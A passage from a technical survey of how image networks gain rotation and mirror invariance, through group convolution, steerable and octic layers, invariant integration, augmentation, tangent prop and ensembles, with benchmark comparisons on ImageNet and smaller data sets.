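A network could also take the maximum over orientations after every layer, which would keep the feature maps small but lose the relative orientation of neighbouring features. For example, if only the left and middle pixels of the top row are light, the first-layer channels are 2, 0, 0 and 1. Their maximum is 2, the same as for the corner, so a network that pools after the first layer gives both images the same value at this position. The second layer in the table still separates them, with a maximum of 3 for the two light pixels and 4 for the corner.

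Cohen and Welling tested group convolution on rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits at random angles. An ordinary seven-layer network had an error of 5.03%. Group convolution with pooling after every layer lowered this to 3.21%, and pooling only after the last convolution lowered it to 2.28%.

For some tasks, a network should not pool over positions, or should not pool over orientations. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies group convolution to microscope slides. For classification, the final pooling makes the output invariant. For segmentation, the network pools only over orientations, so the output mask rotates with the slide. In a traffic-sign classifier, a designer could use group convolution in the early layers, since edges occur in all directions, and then pass the four orientation channels to an ordinary final layer. That layer could still distinguish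 an arrow that points right from one that points up.

### Fewer weights, but not less computation

An ordinary layer with 20 input maps, 20 output maps and 3×3 filters has 20 × 20 × 9 = 3,600 weights. Cohen and Welling replaced 20 filters with 10, each in four orientations. This doubles the number of maps to 40 but keeps the number of weights at 10 × 10 × 4 × 9 = 3,600. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) gives the general formula for k×k filters as C_in · C_out · |G| · k² weights, where C_in and C_out count the filters in the two layers and |G| counts only the orientations.

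The program expands these weights into a full set of filters before it convolves them with the maps. In the example, the expanded set contains 40 × 40 × 9 = 14,400 numbers, so each position needs four times as many multiplications as in the ordinary layer. Cohen and Welling describe the overhead of their method as negligible, but they are referring to the work of rotating the filters. The network still needs more computation than an ordinary network with the same number of weights.

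### Steerable layers

Group convolution represents a feature by four values, one for each orientation, and a quarter turn changes their order. A steerable layer allows other representations. The designer chooses a matrix ρ₁(g) that describes how the transformation g changes the input features, and a matrix ρ₂(g) for the output features. The weight matrix W is equivariant if it satisfies:

ρ₂(g)W = Wρ₁(g) for every g in the group

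If the input and output features change in the same way, this condition means that W commutes with the transformation. *E(2)-Equivariant Graph Planning for Navigation* (2023) shows that group convolution for quarter turns is the special case in which the matrices only reorder the channels. *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (2018) classifies ordinary, group and steerable convolutions in one scheme, by group and type of feature.

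The choice of representation affects how much computation a layer needs. Two features p and q may swap places when the image is mirrored, as the responses of a filter and of its mirror image do. A 2×2 weight matrix commutes with this swap only if its outputs have the form ap + bq and bp + aq. This reduces the number of independent weights from four to two, but the layer still performs four multiplications.

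The network can instead store the sum s = p + q and the difference t = p − q. Mirroring leaves s unchanged and reverses the sign of t. The same layer then multiplies s by a + b and t by a − b, so it needs only two multiplications. No weight can connect s with t, because a contribution from t to the new s would change sign under mirroring, and the new s must stay the same. Bökman and colleagues used this representation to halve the computation in the linear layers of several image networks.

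### The octic layer

*Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to the octic group and applies it to vision transformers. The octic group consists of the four quarter turns and their four combinations with a mirror flip. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers exchange information between tokens, and linear layers process each token separately. The linear layers take up most of the running time in large models.

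The designer divides each token into blocks of eight numbers, one for each member of the group. An unrestricted layer that maps one block to another has 8 × 8 = 64 weights and performs 64 multiplications. As in the mirror example, the network does not store the eight numbers themselves but eight combinations of them, which change as simply as possible:

| Part of the block | After a quarter turn | After a mirror flip | Weights | Multiplications |
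|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | unchanged | unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| One number | unchanged | opposite sign | 1 | 1 |
| One number | opposite sign | unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| One number | opposite sign | opposite sign | 1 | 1 |
| Two pairs of numbers | each pair turns like an arrow | each pair flips like an arrow | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | | 8 | 12 |

The layer cannot mix parts that change in different ways, for the same reason it could not mix s and t. It can mix the two pairs, because both change like the coordinates of an arrow. Mixing them takes four weights. A quarter turn swaps the horizontal and vertical coordinates and flips the sign of one, so the layer has to apply the same four weights to both, which takes eight multiplications.

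An octic layer therefore has 8 times fewer weights than an ordinary one and performs about 5.33 (64/12) times fewer multiplications. A layer that maps tokens of 1,280 numbers to tokens of the same length needs 204,800 weights instead of 1,638,400.

The other parts of the transformer also have to be equivariant. A non-linear function cannot act directly on a number that changes sign, so the network converts each block back to its eight original values, applies the function to each, then reverses the conversion. Attention needs no extra restriction once its linear layers are equivariant, because it compares two tokens by their dot product, which stays the same when both turn or flip together. Vision transformers also add a list of numbers to each token to mark the position of its patch. Nordström and colleagues require these lists to match wherever a rotation or flip moves one patch to the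 place of another. The lists still differ between other positions, so the network is not equivariant to shifts.

In most of their experiments, Nordström and colleagues used octic layers only in the first half of the network. One version then converts the features to invariant ones, while another continues with ordinary layers and is no longer exactly invariant. Both roughly match the accuracy of ordinary transformers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

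The gain in speed is smaller than the saving in arithmetic. When Nordström and colleagues made all blocks of ViT-L, a transformer with about 300 million weights, octic, the number of arithmetic operations fell by a factor of 4.58, but the network ran only 1.32 times as fast. Graphics processors spend much of their time moving data when the matrices are small. For an architecture with 22 billion weights, which they timed but did not train, the number of operations fell by a factor of 5.18 and the network ran 3.54 times as fast.

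### Invariant integration

An equivariant network for classification needs a last step that makes its features invariant. Maximum pooling over positions keeps only one value from each feature map. *Invariant Integration in Deep Convolutional Feature Space* (Rath and Condurache, 2020) replaces this pooling with invariant integration, a method that Schulz-Mirbach developed for pattern recognition in the 1990s. The network still takes the maximum over orientations beforehand.

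Invariant integration applies orbit averaging to the last feature maps. It averages a monomial, which is a product of a few values from the map, each raised to a power. For rotations and shifts, the program multiplies a value by one or more neighbours at fixed distances, rotates this arrangement around the value, and averages the products over all angles and positions. This requires running the network only once, while averaging the whole network's output over a group of four rotations would require four runs.

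Two 3×3 feature maps each contain two ones and seven zeros. The ones are side by side in the first map and in opposite corners in the second. Both maps have a maximum of 1 and a mean of 2/9, so neither max pooling nor average pooling over the whole map can distinguish them. The average product of neighbouring values does distinguish them. Each value is multiplied separately by the values above, below, left and right of it, with values outside the map counted as zero. In the first map, 2 of the 36 products equal 1, so the average is 1/18. In the second map, the average is 0.

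There are too many possible monomials to compute them all. Rath and Condurache first trained the network without the new layer, then used a linear classifier to choose monomials that helped with classification, and then retrained the whole network. They used five monomials and eight angles. A factor close to zero would make the product, and the training signal that passes through it, very small, so they also shifted the feature values to make the smallest about 1.

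In their experiments on rotated MNIST, which Rath reports again in his dissertation, invariant integration lowered the error of a strong equivariant network from 0.88% to 0.80%. When the training set also included randomly rotated copies, the error was 0.72% with invariant integration and 0.71% with pooling. Invariant integration helped more when the network was trained on only a small part of the training set.

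Rath and Condurache (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks with Efficient Guaranteed Invariances*, prefer a simpler version of invariant integration that replaces the monomials with a trainable weighted sum. They report that it is easier to train and performs best for rotations among the versions they compared. However, a weighted sum is linear, and a linear invariant can depend only on the average over the group. Applying the same weights at every position and averaging the results gives the mean of the map times the sum of the weights, apart from edge effects. This version therefore retains hardly more of each map than average pooling does. The argument that invariant integration discards less information applies to non-linear functions such as products, so the good results of the weighted sum need a different explanation.

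*On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (2026) takes another approach, using layers that compute moments, which are complex numbers with a magnitude and a phase. When the image turns by an angle, the phase of the k-th moment changes by k times that angle, while its magnitude stays the same. The magnitudes alone would be invariant but would discard all the phases, so the method also subtracts k times the first moment's phase from the k-th moment's phase, which gives another invariant. Suppose the first two phases are 30 and 100 degrees. After a turn by 20 degrees they are 50 and 140 degrees, but the second phase minus twice the first is still 40 degrees.

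### Costs and limits

All these methods require the designer to specify the group before training, so they don't cover changes that don't form a group, such as occlusion. Changes of scale are a borderline case, because shrinking an image destroys detail that enlarging cannot restore, so shrinking lacks the inverse that a group requires. Rath and Condurache handle changes of scale by dividing one average of monomials by another. Enlarging the pattern multiplies both averages by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

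Combining groups also multiplies the number of responses a network has to store. With 8 rotations and 4 scales, it stores 32 for each filter. Rath and Condurache instead use parallel branches, each invariant to different transformations, and let training determine how much each branch contributes. The combined network is then not exactly invariant to all the transformations together. For a group with too many members to list, it may be more practical to turn each input to a standard pose before it enters the network.

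The designer of a steerable layer must also choose how many features of each type to include. Bökman and colleagues use equal numbers of features that stay the same when the input is mirrored and features that change sign. They note that this may not be the best ratio, because ordinary networks trained for classification often learn more features of the first type.

On a square pixel grid, a layer can be exactly equivariant only to quarter turns. For other angles, the program has to interpolate the filter's weights, and Rath and Condurache note that the resulting errors weaken the guarantee of equivariance. A hexagonal grid allows exact turns of 60 degrees, but cameras rarely record images on one.

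Steerable filters avoid interpolating the weights. For suitably shaped edge filters, the filter at angle θ equals cos θ times the horizontal filter plus sin θ times the vertical one, so a program can calculate it for any angle. But the photograph still consists of square pixels, so a sign photographed at a 10-degree tilt does not have exactly the pixel values that rotating the upright photograph would give. For such angles, the network is only approximately equivariant, and the error has to be measured.

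## How is an invariance taught through training?

A network can learn an invariance that its layers do not enforce. The most common method is data augmentation, which means training the network on transformed copies of the examples with their original labels. It requires only a program that produces the copies, so it also works for transformations that are hard to build into a layer, such as a 10-degree tilt or a random crop.

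### Sampling from each orbit

At each step of ordinary augmented training, the program draws a few examples, applies a random transformation to each, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results. Chen and colleagues show that, on average over the random choices, these steps lower the orbit average of the loss:

(1/n) Σᵢ (1/|G|) Σ_g L(θ, gxᵢ, yᵢ)

Here L(θ, x, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on input x with label y. The program samples one member of an orbit at a time, so it never has to store the whole orbit. Unlike orbit averaging, augmentation averages only the loss, not the outputs, so the network can still give different outputs for inputs in the same orbit.

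The benefit comes from lower variance. Different training samples lead to different weights, and augmentation reduces these differences if the group leaves the distribution of examples unchanged. For any quantity f that a program calculates from an example, the variance then splits into two parts:

variance of f(x) = variance of f̄(x) + average variance of f within an orbit

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) applies this to the loss and notes that augmentation removes the within-orbit part. Chen and colleagues apply it to the gradient, which determines how an example changes the weights. Augmentation helps most when the gradient varies a lot within each orbit.

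For example, suppose a designer wants to estimate the mean brightness of the top-left pixel from n pictures of 2×2 pixels. If each pixel has variance 1, the average of the n top-left pixels has variance 1/n. Rotating each picture by quarter turns brings each of its four pixels into that corner, so the augmented estimate averages 4n pixels. Its variance is 1/(4n) if the pixels vary independently. If any two pixels of a picture have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 0.925/n, so the rotated copies add hardly any information.

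If the group changes the distribution, augmentation also introduces a bias. Suppose the sky makes the top pixels 0.2 brighter on average than the bottom ones. The augmented estimate is off by 0.1 on average, and if the pixels are independent, its expected squared error is 0.01 + 1/(4n). This is lower than the error without augmentation, 1/n, only when there are fewer than 75 pictures. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off and conclude that augmentation may not always help when the invariance is only approximate.

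Augmentation also reduces variance when the transformations don't form a group because they lack inverses, as with crops, as long as they leave the distribution unchanged. However, Chen and colleagues show that augmentation cannot always use the data as efficiently as a method that considers only invariant models.

### Penalizing the derivative

In the early 1990s, Simard, Victorri and colleagues proposed a penalty in *Tangent Prop* as an alternative to training on transformed copies. They argued that slightly distorted copies are so similar to the originals that each adds little information, which makes training slow.

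Let s(α, x) be the image x rotated by an angle α. The tangent vector v(x) is the derivative of s(α, x) with respect to α at α = 0, and it gives the rate at which each pixel changes as the rotation begins. To approximate it, the program smooths the image, rotates it by a tiny angle, subtracts the unrotated image and divides by the angle. Training then minimizes:

E + μ Σₓ ‖∂f(s(α, x))/∂α‖², with the derivative at α = 0

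E is the ordinary training error, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. By the chain rule, the derivative equals J(x)v(x), where J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels. Simard and colleagues extended backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating gradients, to handle this term.

For example, rotating a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane about the origin has the tangent vector (−x₂, x₁). For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the single training point (1, 0), the tangent vector is (0, 1) and the derivative of f along it is w₂, so the penalty is μw₂², which drives w₂ towards zero. But if w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1, rotating the point by a quarter turn still changes the output from 1 to 0. The penalty only makes the model insensitive to small rotations of the training points.

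The designer adds one penalty term for each transformation. A network with zero derivative for horizontal and vertical shifts also has zero derivative for diagonal ones, because the tangent vector of a diagonal shift is a linear combination of the other two. Combinations of six tangent vectors cover all small shifts, rotations, stretches and shears of an image.

In a small test, Simard and colleagues trained a network with one input to learn a function with three flat stretches. Tangent prop needed one training point for each stretch and reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through the data. Training on distorted copies needed 8,000 passes, and each pass took longer, so tangent prop was about ten times faster. Simard and colleagues tuned both methods, but they chose the task to show tangent prop's advantage.

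### Why small augmentations act like a penalty

Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, shows how the two methods are related. For a label y and squared error, the error on a transformed example contains the difference y − f(gx). Leen adds and subtracts f(x), which splits this difference into y − f(x) and f(x) − f(gx). Squaring the sum and averaging over examples and transformations gives:

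augmented error = mean of (y − f(x))² + mean of (f(x) − f(gx))² + 2 · mean of (y − f(x))(f(x) − f(gx))

The first term is the original error, and the second penalizes any change in the output. The third is a correlation between the error on the labels and the error in the invariance. It is zero if f is already invariant or if f(x) equals the average label for x.

For a rotation by a small random angle with mean zero and variance σ², f(gx) − f(x) is approximately the angle times the derivative, so the second term is approximately σ² times the mean squared derivative. This is the tangent-prop penalty, weighted by the variance of the distortions. If the model is flexible enough to match the average label of every original input, the correlation term does not affect the best weights at this order of approximation.

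In the plane example, let the point (1, 0) have the label y. Its rotated copy gives the output w₁cos α + w₂sin α. Expanding the squared error for small angles and averaging gives:

(y − w₁)² + σ²w₂² + σ²w₁(y − w₁)

The last term is zero when the model fits the original point, because then w₁ = y. Suppose w₁ = y = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. If the copies are rotated by ±0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the exact augmented error is 0.00252 and the formula gives 0.00250. At ±1 radian (about 57 degrees), the exact error is 0.388 but the formula gives only 0.25. The equivalence therefore does not apply to the quarter turns in earlier sections.

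Leen compares only the final weights of the two methods, so this result is consistent with the difference in training speed that Simard and colleagues found. A designer can strengthen tangent prop by raising μ without changing the distortions, whereas stronger augmentation requires larger distortions, which may eventually change the correct label. Adding independent noise to every pixel is a special case of Leen's result. It penalizes the derivative in all directions, so it makes the output smoother in general rather than teaching a particular invariance.

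### Hints and unlabelled pairs

The second term in Leen's formula does not contain the label, so a designer can also teach an invariance with unlabelled pairs. Yaser Abu-Mostafa of the California Institute of Technology proposed a similar penalty in his work on "hints". *Monotonicity Hints*, by Sill and Abu-Mostafa, defines a hint as any side information about the function to be learned. Its example is that the output should only rise, or only fall, as a certain input increases.

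An invariance hint can be given without a formula for the transformation. *Invariance Hints and the VC Dimension* (1992) defines an invariance by dividing the possible inputs into parts and requiring equal outputs within each part. Two photographs of the same sign, one with a branch in front of it, could belong to the same part even though no group of image transformations connects them. Pairing them requires knowing that they show the same sign, but not which sign it is.

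*Hints and the VC Dimension* (Abu-Mostafa, 1993) analyses how a hint changes the VC dimension of the functions a learner can choose from. It also derives a VC dimension for the hint itself and uses it to estimate how many examples a learner needs to "absorb" the hint.

The 512 images of 3×3 pixels from the section on effective capacity form 140 orbits. Suppose each input is now a pair of images from one orbit, and a classifier's answer is whether it gives them the same label. If images A and B have the same label, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. An orbit of k images therefore allows at most k − 1 independent answers, and all 140 orbits together allow at most 512 − 140 = 372. The original VC dimension of 512 splits into 372 for the hint and 140 for the labels that remain to be learned.

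By the bound for a finite hypothesis space, if a classifier gives both members of each pair the same label on 2,609 random pairs, then with 95% confidence it gives different labels on at most 10% of all such pairs. None of these pairs needs a label. If the learner learns the hint completely, it needs only the 1,001 labelled examples calculated earlier, instead of 3,579. The hint therefore replaces most of the labelled data with unlabelled data, which is usually cheaper to collect.

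### Consistency losses and self-supervised training

A penalty for giving different outputs on two versions of an input is now called a consistency loss. For classification, it can compare the class probabilities or the raw scores from which the network calculates them. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) point out that comparing raw scores is stricter, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In their experiments, comparing raw scores also gave better overall invariance and accuracy.

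A network that gives the same output for every input has a consistency loss of zero. When labels are available, the ordinary loss rules out this solution. Self-supervised training has no labels, so it needs another safeguard. Contrastive methods, for example, train a network to give similar representations to two random transformations of the same picture and different representations to different pictures. A designer can later train a small classifier on these representations with relatively few labels.

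In this kind of training, the augmentations determine which differences the representation tends to lose. If the designer includes mirror flips, the representations of "turn left" and "turn right" signs become similar, and a later classifier may be unable to separate them. Strong colour changes can have the same effect on signs that differ mainly in colour. If the training used labels, the ordinary loss would at least penalise confusing these signs.

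### Learning which invariance to use

A designer may know that small tilts don't matter but not how large a tilt can be before it matters. The designer can't find this limit by minimizing training error, because requiring an invariance never makes the training examples easier to fit. An unrestricted network could reach the minimum error with no invariance at all.

One way to choose an augmentation scheme is to try many and keep the one that works best on held-out data. Chen and colleagues mention AutoAugment, which searches for a scheme by reinforcement learning, and RandAugment, which makes the search much smaller. Augerino, published by Benton and colleagues in 2020, instead learns the range of transformations together with the network's weights. It averages the network's outputs over transformations from this range, and its loss includes a term that rewards a wider range. The range grows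 until widening it further would raise the loss on the labels by more than the reward, for example when rotations become large enough to confuse 6 with 9.

Other methods use the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all functions a model allows, weighted by their prior probabilities. Suppose a sample contains 20 different 3×3 images from 8 orbits, and images from the same orbit always have the same label. If all labellings a classifier allows are equally likely beforehand, an unrestricted classifier gives these labels a probability of 2^(−20), and an invariant classifier gives them 2^(−8). The marginal likelihood is 4,096 times higher for the invariant classifier. If images from the same orbit had different labels, the invariant classifier would give the observed labels a probability of zero.

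If all 20 images come from different orbits, both models give the labels a probability of 2^(−20), so the sample provides no evidence about the invariance. Real photographs, like those in CIFAR-10, are almost never exact rotated copies of each other, so a method that learns an invariance from them needs further assumptions, such as that similar images have similar labels. For deep networks, the method must also approximate the marginal likelihood, because the average over all weights is too hard to calculate.

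### Learned invariance away from the training data

All these methods reduce differences between outputs on the training examples and their transformed copies. They do not guarantee equal outputs for other inputs. Moskalev and colleagues tested how closely learned invariance resembles the "genuine" invariance of a network with shared weights. They trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits in four orientations, leaving out the 9 because it looks like a rotated 6. All three versions used augmentation:

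| | Accuracy | Difference in raw scores | Agreement on important pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The last column compares the pixels that most influenced the network's answer, after turning them back to a common orientation. The network trained with augmentation alone relied on different parts of a digit in different orientations. Its large difference in raw scores is less serious than it looks, because raw scores can change a lot without changing the predicted class. The difference in class probabilities was much smaller.

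Moskalev and colleagues then gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. The network trained with augmentation alone quickly gave less invariant class probabilities, even with a slight blend, while networks with shared weights or the penalty kept theirs nearly invariant. For rotations, however, the penalty did not help the network keep more of its accuracy on the blended pictures.

The penalty also lowered accuracy on the original digits, from 94.0% to 87.9%. Moskalev and colleagues attribute this to a loss of sensitivity to all changes in the input, including those that distinguish one digit from another. Their measurements support this, because the penalized networks responded much less to the most disruptive small change. Their proof is weaker evidence because it covers a linear network and one transformation, and in that case the penalty reduces sensitivity only along the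 difference between x and gx. They also chose a penalty strong enough to reach an agreement of at least 0.95, and a weaker one might lower accuracy less.

Learned invariance is also partial inside larger networks. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) measured how closely a network's internal features match before and after small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. In the deepest layer of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, augmentation raised the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41, where a value near 1 means no change. The network's output could still be invariant, because later pooling can remove the remaining differences. Augmentation also raised the equivariance score, from about 0.45 to 0.62, so the network did not become more invariant by discarding information about position.

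### A guarantee for ensembles

Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that augmentation can give exact equivariance for every possible input, even one unlike the training data. The result applies to the average output of many networks that start from different random weights, not to any one of them. It holds throughout training under these conditions:

- The group is finite, and the training set contains every transformed copy of every example.
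- The networks are infinitely wide and train on the squared error.
- The average covers all possible starting weights.

Under these conditions, the average prediction for an invariant label is a weighted sum of the training labels:

μ(x) = Σᵢⱼ Θ(x, xᵢ) Mᵢⱼ yⱼ

The kernel Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly training on xᵢ affects the output for x, and the numbers Mᵢⱼ depend on the training inputs and the training time. Θ stays the same when both of its inputs are rotated together, so rotating x has the same effect as rotating every training input the opposite way. Because the training set already contains all the rotated copies with the same labels, rotating them only reorders the terms of the sum.

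*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that averaging over networks trained on augmented data can give an invariant output even if the networks are not infinitely wide. If each pixel's first-layer weights in a fully connected network are swapped with those of its mirror-image pixel, the new network gives a flipped picture the same output that the old one gives the original. If both sets of starting weights are equally likely and the training data contain both versions of each picture equally often, the two networks remain mirror images of each other on average. Averaging over all such pairs makes the output invariant.

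This argument also covers continuous groups, such as all rotations, and ordinary training with randomly chosen augmentations. It requires an architecture that can represent the transformed network. This can fail when a convolutional filter covers an asymmetric set of pixels, because the architecture may not allow the filter's rotated copy. For infinitely wide networks, *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows that the average of ordinary networks trained with augmentation also matches the average of group convolutional networks.

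A real ensemble is finite, so its average is only approximately invariant. Gerken and Kessel bound the number of networks required. For example, 78 very wide networks are enough to bring the average within 0.05 of the ideal one with 95% probability if their outputs for an input have a standard deviation of 0.2. Halving the permitted difference requires about four times as many networks.

Their experiments show how much averaging helps in practice. In a physics task on a 5×5 grid, rotating the grid changed individual networks' energy predictions for unfamiliar inputs by about 82% of a typical energy, but changed the average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks by about 0.8%. They also trained networks on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, a single network gave the same answer for 12.8 of a digit's 16 orientations, and an ensemble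 of 100 networks did so for 15.2. A network with built-in symmetry reached 15.1 rather than 16 because interpolation errors made its invariance inexact. All these networks could only choose among types of clothing, so their answers about the digits were wrong even when they were consistent.

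## How much does invariance help in image recognition?

Built-in symmetry helps image recognition most when there are few training images. On large sets of photographs, it mainly saves computation. The measured gain also depends on how the networks are compared, because a symmetric network rarely matches an ordinary one in number of weights, computation and training data all at once.

### Small and medium-sized training sets

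Early experiments used images in which every orientation is equally likely, which favours rotation invariance. For example, Cohen and Welling (2016) and Rath and Condurache (2020) both reported gains on rotated MNIST.

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, looked for similar gains on ordinary photographs using ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022 that rivals vision transformers. They built a version with layers equivariant to quarter turns. The equivariant version has 8.4 million weights instead of 50.3 million and needs 37% fewer arithmetic operations. They trained both networks from random starting weights on nine data sets with 3,300 to 262,000 training images, and repeated each run three times.

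The symmetric network produces one list of features for each of the four orientations. In one version, the final layer has separate weights for each list, so it can still distinguish an upright object from a turned one. Another version first converts the four lists into a description that is the same for all four orientations. Only this second version is invariant. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the data sets in order of size:

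| Data set | Ordinary | Ordinary, trained with quarter turns | Invariant | Symmetric layers, free final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 56.1 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 71.4 |
| Aircraft | 29.1 | 16.0 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| Office-Home (objects) | 54.7 | 39.9 | 58.4 | 65.8 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 54.8 | 42.7 | 60.7 | 67.8 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 35.8 | 25.1 | 27.7 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1 | 60.8 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
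| MINC-2500 (materials) | 64.1 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| Food-101 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| PCam (tissue) | 83.2 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 67.5 |

The version with a free final layer beat the ordinary network in all 27 paired runs, by 10.3 points on average. The invariant version beat it by only 5.3 points on average and was 8 points worse on scenes. Much of the benefit therefore came from sharing features across orientations inside the network, and letting the final layer use orientation added more.

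Hölzl and colleagues also tested the final layer by replacing its four sets of weights with their average after training. This removes all information about orientation, and accuracy fell by 9.2 points. The drop probably overstates the value of that information, because they did not retrain the network afterwards. The invariant version, which they trained separately, was only 5.0 points behind.

Symmetric layers can help more on images with a natural upright than on images without one. They gained 27.9 points on aircraft photographs, which are nearly always upright, and only 1.85 on the tissue images in PCam. To measure whether images have a natural upright, Hölzl and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell original images from randomly rotated ones. It was right 87.6% of the time on aircraft and 50.2% of the time on PCam, no better than guessing. Shared filters can still help on aircraft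 because the edges and corners in the photographs point in many directions.

The gain on tissue may be small for other reasons. PCam is the largest of the nine data sets, and all networks were trained on it with horizontal and vertical flips. The two flips together make a half turn, so the ordinary network's training already covered much of the symmetry. The symmetric network kept a lead of 2.25 points on Camelyon17, another set of tissue images, without further training on that set.

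Across the nine data sets, the gain fell by 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in training images. The fitted line predicts a gain of about 14 points with 10,000 images, 4 points with 100,000 and none with about 267,000. These estimates are rough because the data sets also differ in subject and number of classes.

The number of weights is another possible cause. When Hölzl and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much smaller ConvNeXt, the gain was 4.8 points, against 11.8 for the larger one. They take this as a hint that bigger symmetric networks could gain even more. But a network with 50 million weights may overfit a few thousand photographs, and a smaller ordinary network would overfit less. A comparison at equal numbers of weights would help separate the two explanations.

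The result changed when both networks learned from ImageNet before training on each smaller data set. The symmetric network was then worse on all nine data sets, by 2.8 points on average. Pre-training raised the ordinary network's average accuracy by about 27 points, so a designer with a few thousand labelled photographs would gain much more from a pre-trained ordinary network than from symmetric layers alone.

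### ImageNet

ImageNet-1K contains about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2025, Nordström and colleagues trained both versions of their octic vision transformer on it, the invariant one and a hybrid whose second half consists of ordinary layers. They report these results for two sizes:

| Network | Accuracy | Operations per image (billions) | Images per second | Change on rotated images (points) |
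|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14, ordinary | 84.6% | 167.8 | 569 | −12.6 |
| ViT-H/14, invariant | 84.7% | 104.0 | 657 | 0.0 |
| ViT-H/14, hybrid | 85.0% | 102.3 | 660 | −13.4 |
| ViT-L/16, ordinary | 84.2% | 61.9 | 1,421 | −13.4 |
| ViT-L/16, invariant | 84.0% | 38.5 | 1,618 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/16, hybrid | 84.5% | 37.7 | 1,615 | −13.6 |

The invariant ViT-H uses 62% of the ordinary network's operations and the hybrid uses 61%, but they run only about 16% faster. The differences in accuracy are at most 0.4 points, and the figures for the ordinary networks come from earlier papers. The evidence that the invariant and hybrid networks match the ordinary network's accuracy with less computation is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are more accurate.

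The last column shows the scores on test images that Nordström and colleagues rotated at random, without having trained the networks on such rotations. The invariant networks lost nothing, as their construction guarantees for quarter turns, while the others lost about 13 points. If the rotations were an even mix of the four quarter turns, a quarter of the images stayed upright, so the ordinary ViT-H lost about 17 points on the rest. The hybrid lost as much as the ordinary network, although half of its layers are equivariant.

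The octic design also restricts which features a layer can combine, which could affect accuracy even without symmetry. To test this, Nordström and colleagues kept the restricted layers in a smaller hybrid network but replaced its equivariant first layer with an arbitrary one, so that the network was no longer equivariant. Accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.4%, so symmetry itself seems to contribute about half a point in this design.

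They also trained the networks with DINOv2, a self-supervised method, and then fitted simple classifiers to the resulting features. On ImageNet, the ordinary ViT-H reached 81.7% accuracy, the invariant version 81.9% and the hybrid 82.2%. On scene segmentation in ADE20K, the hybrid had the best overlap score at 35.1, followed by the ordinary network at 34.7 and the invariant version at 33.9. On white blood cells, which have no natural upright orientation, the invariant version of ViT-L beat the ordinary one on most measures.

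Mirror symmetry suits photographs better than rotation does, since a mirrored butterfly still belongs to the same species. The fully mirror-invariant networks of Bökman and colleagues have about half the weights of the ordinary ones and need about half the operations:

| Network | Weights in the ordinary version (millions) | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, mirror-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H | 632 | 84.6% | 84.4% |
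| ViT-L | 304 | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| ViT-B | 87 | 83.1% | 82.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 306 | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87 | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 22 | 79.7% | 76.8% |

The largest networks lost little or nothing, but the small ones lost several points, and training the mirror-invariant ViT-S failed. Bökman and colleagues suggest that the standard training settings regularize small symmetric networks too strongly, because those settings were designed for networks with twice as many weights. They trained each network only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. Their small ConvNeXt lost 2.9 points, close to the 2.8 that Hölzl and colleagues' small symmetric network lost after pre-training.

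A designer who wants to save computation could also choose a smaller ordinary network. We can estimate its accuracy by interpolating between neighbouring ordinary sizes on a logarithmic scale of operations. By this estimate, the mirror-invariant transformers are between 0.2 points worse and 0.4 points better than ordinary ones that use the same computation. The invariant octic networks are 0.2 to 0.3 points better, and the octic hybrids 0.6 to 0.7 points better. These gains are much smaller than one might expect from a 40% or 50% saving in computation.

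These designs still improve on earlier ones. Bökman and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison on ImageNet in which rotation-invariant ResNets usually beat ordinary ones with the same number of weights but took far longer to train. Speed still depends on the software. Hölzl and colleagues' symmetric ConvNeXt at first processed fewer than half as many images per second as the ordinary version. It matched that version's speed only after they reorganized the calculations.

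### Does augmentation do as well?

In the experiments of Hölzl and colleagues, training on random quarter turns made the ordinary network worse on every data set, by 7.7 points on average. The invariant network was 13 points ahead of this augmented network. But the test photographs had their usual orientation, which appeared in only about a quarter of the augmented network's training steps. That network had to learn four orientations in the same time the ordinary network had to learn one. An invariant network doesn't need to learn them separately because its outputs for all four are equal from the start.

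Augmentation with tilts of up to 30 degrees lowered accuracy by only 2 points on average, and it raised accuracy slightly on CIFAR-100 and Food-101. The harm therefore depends on which rotations the designer uses, and large ones are a poor choice for upright photographs.

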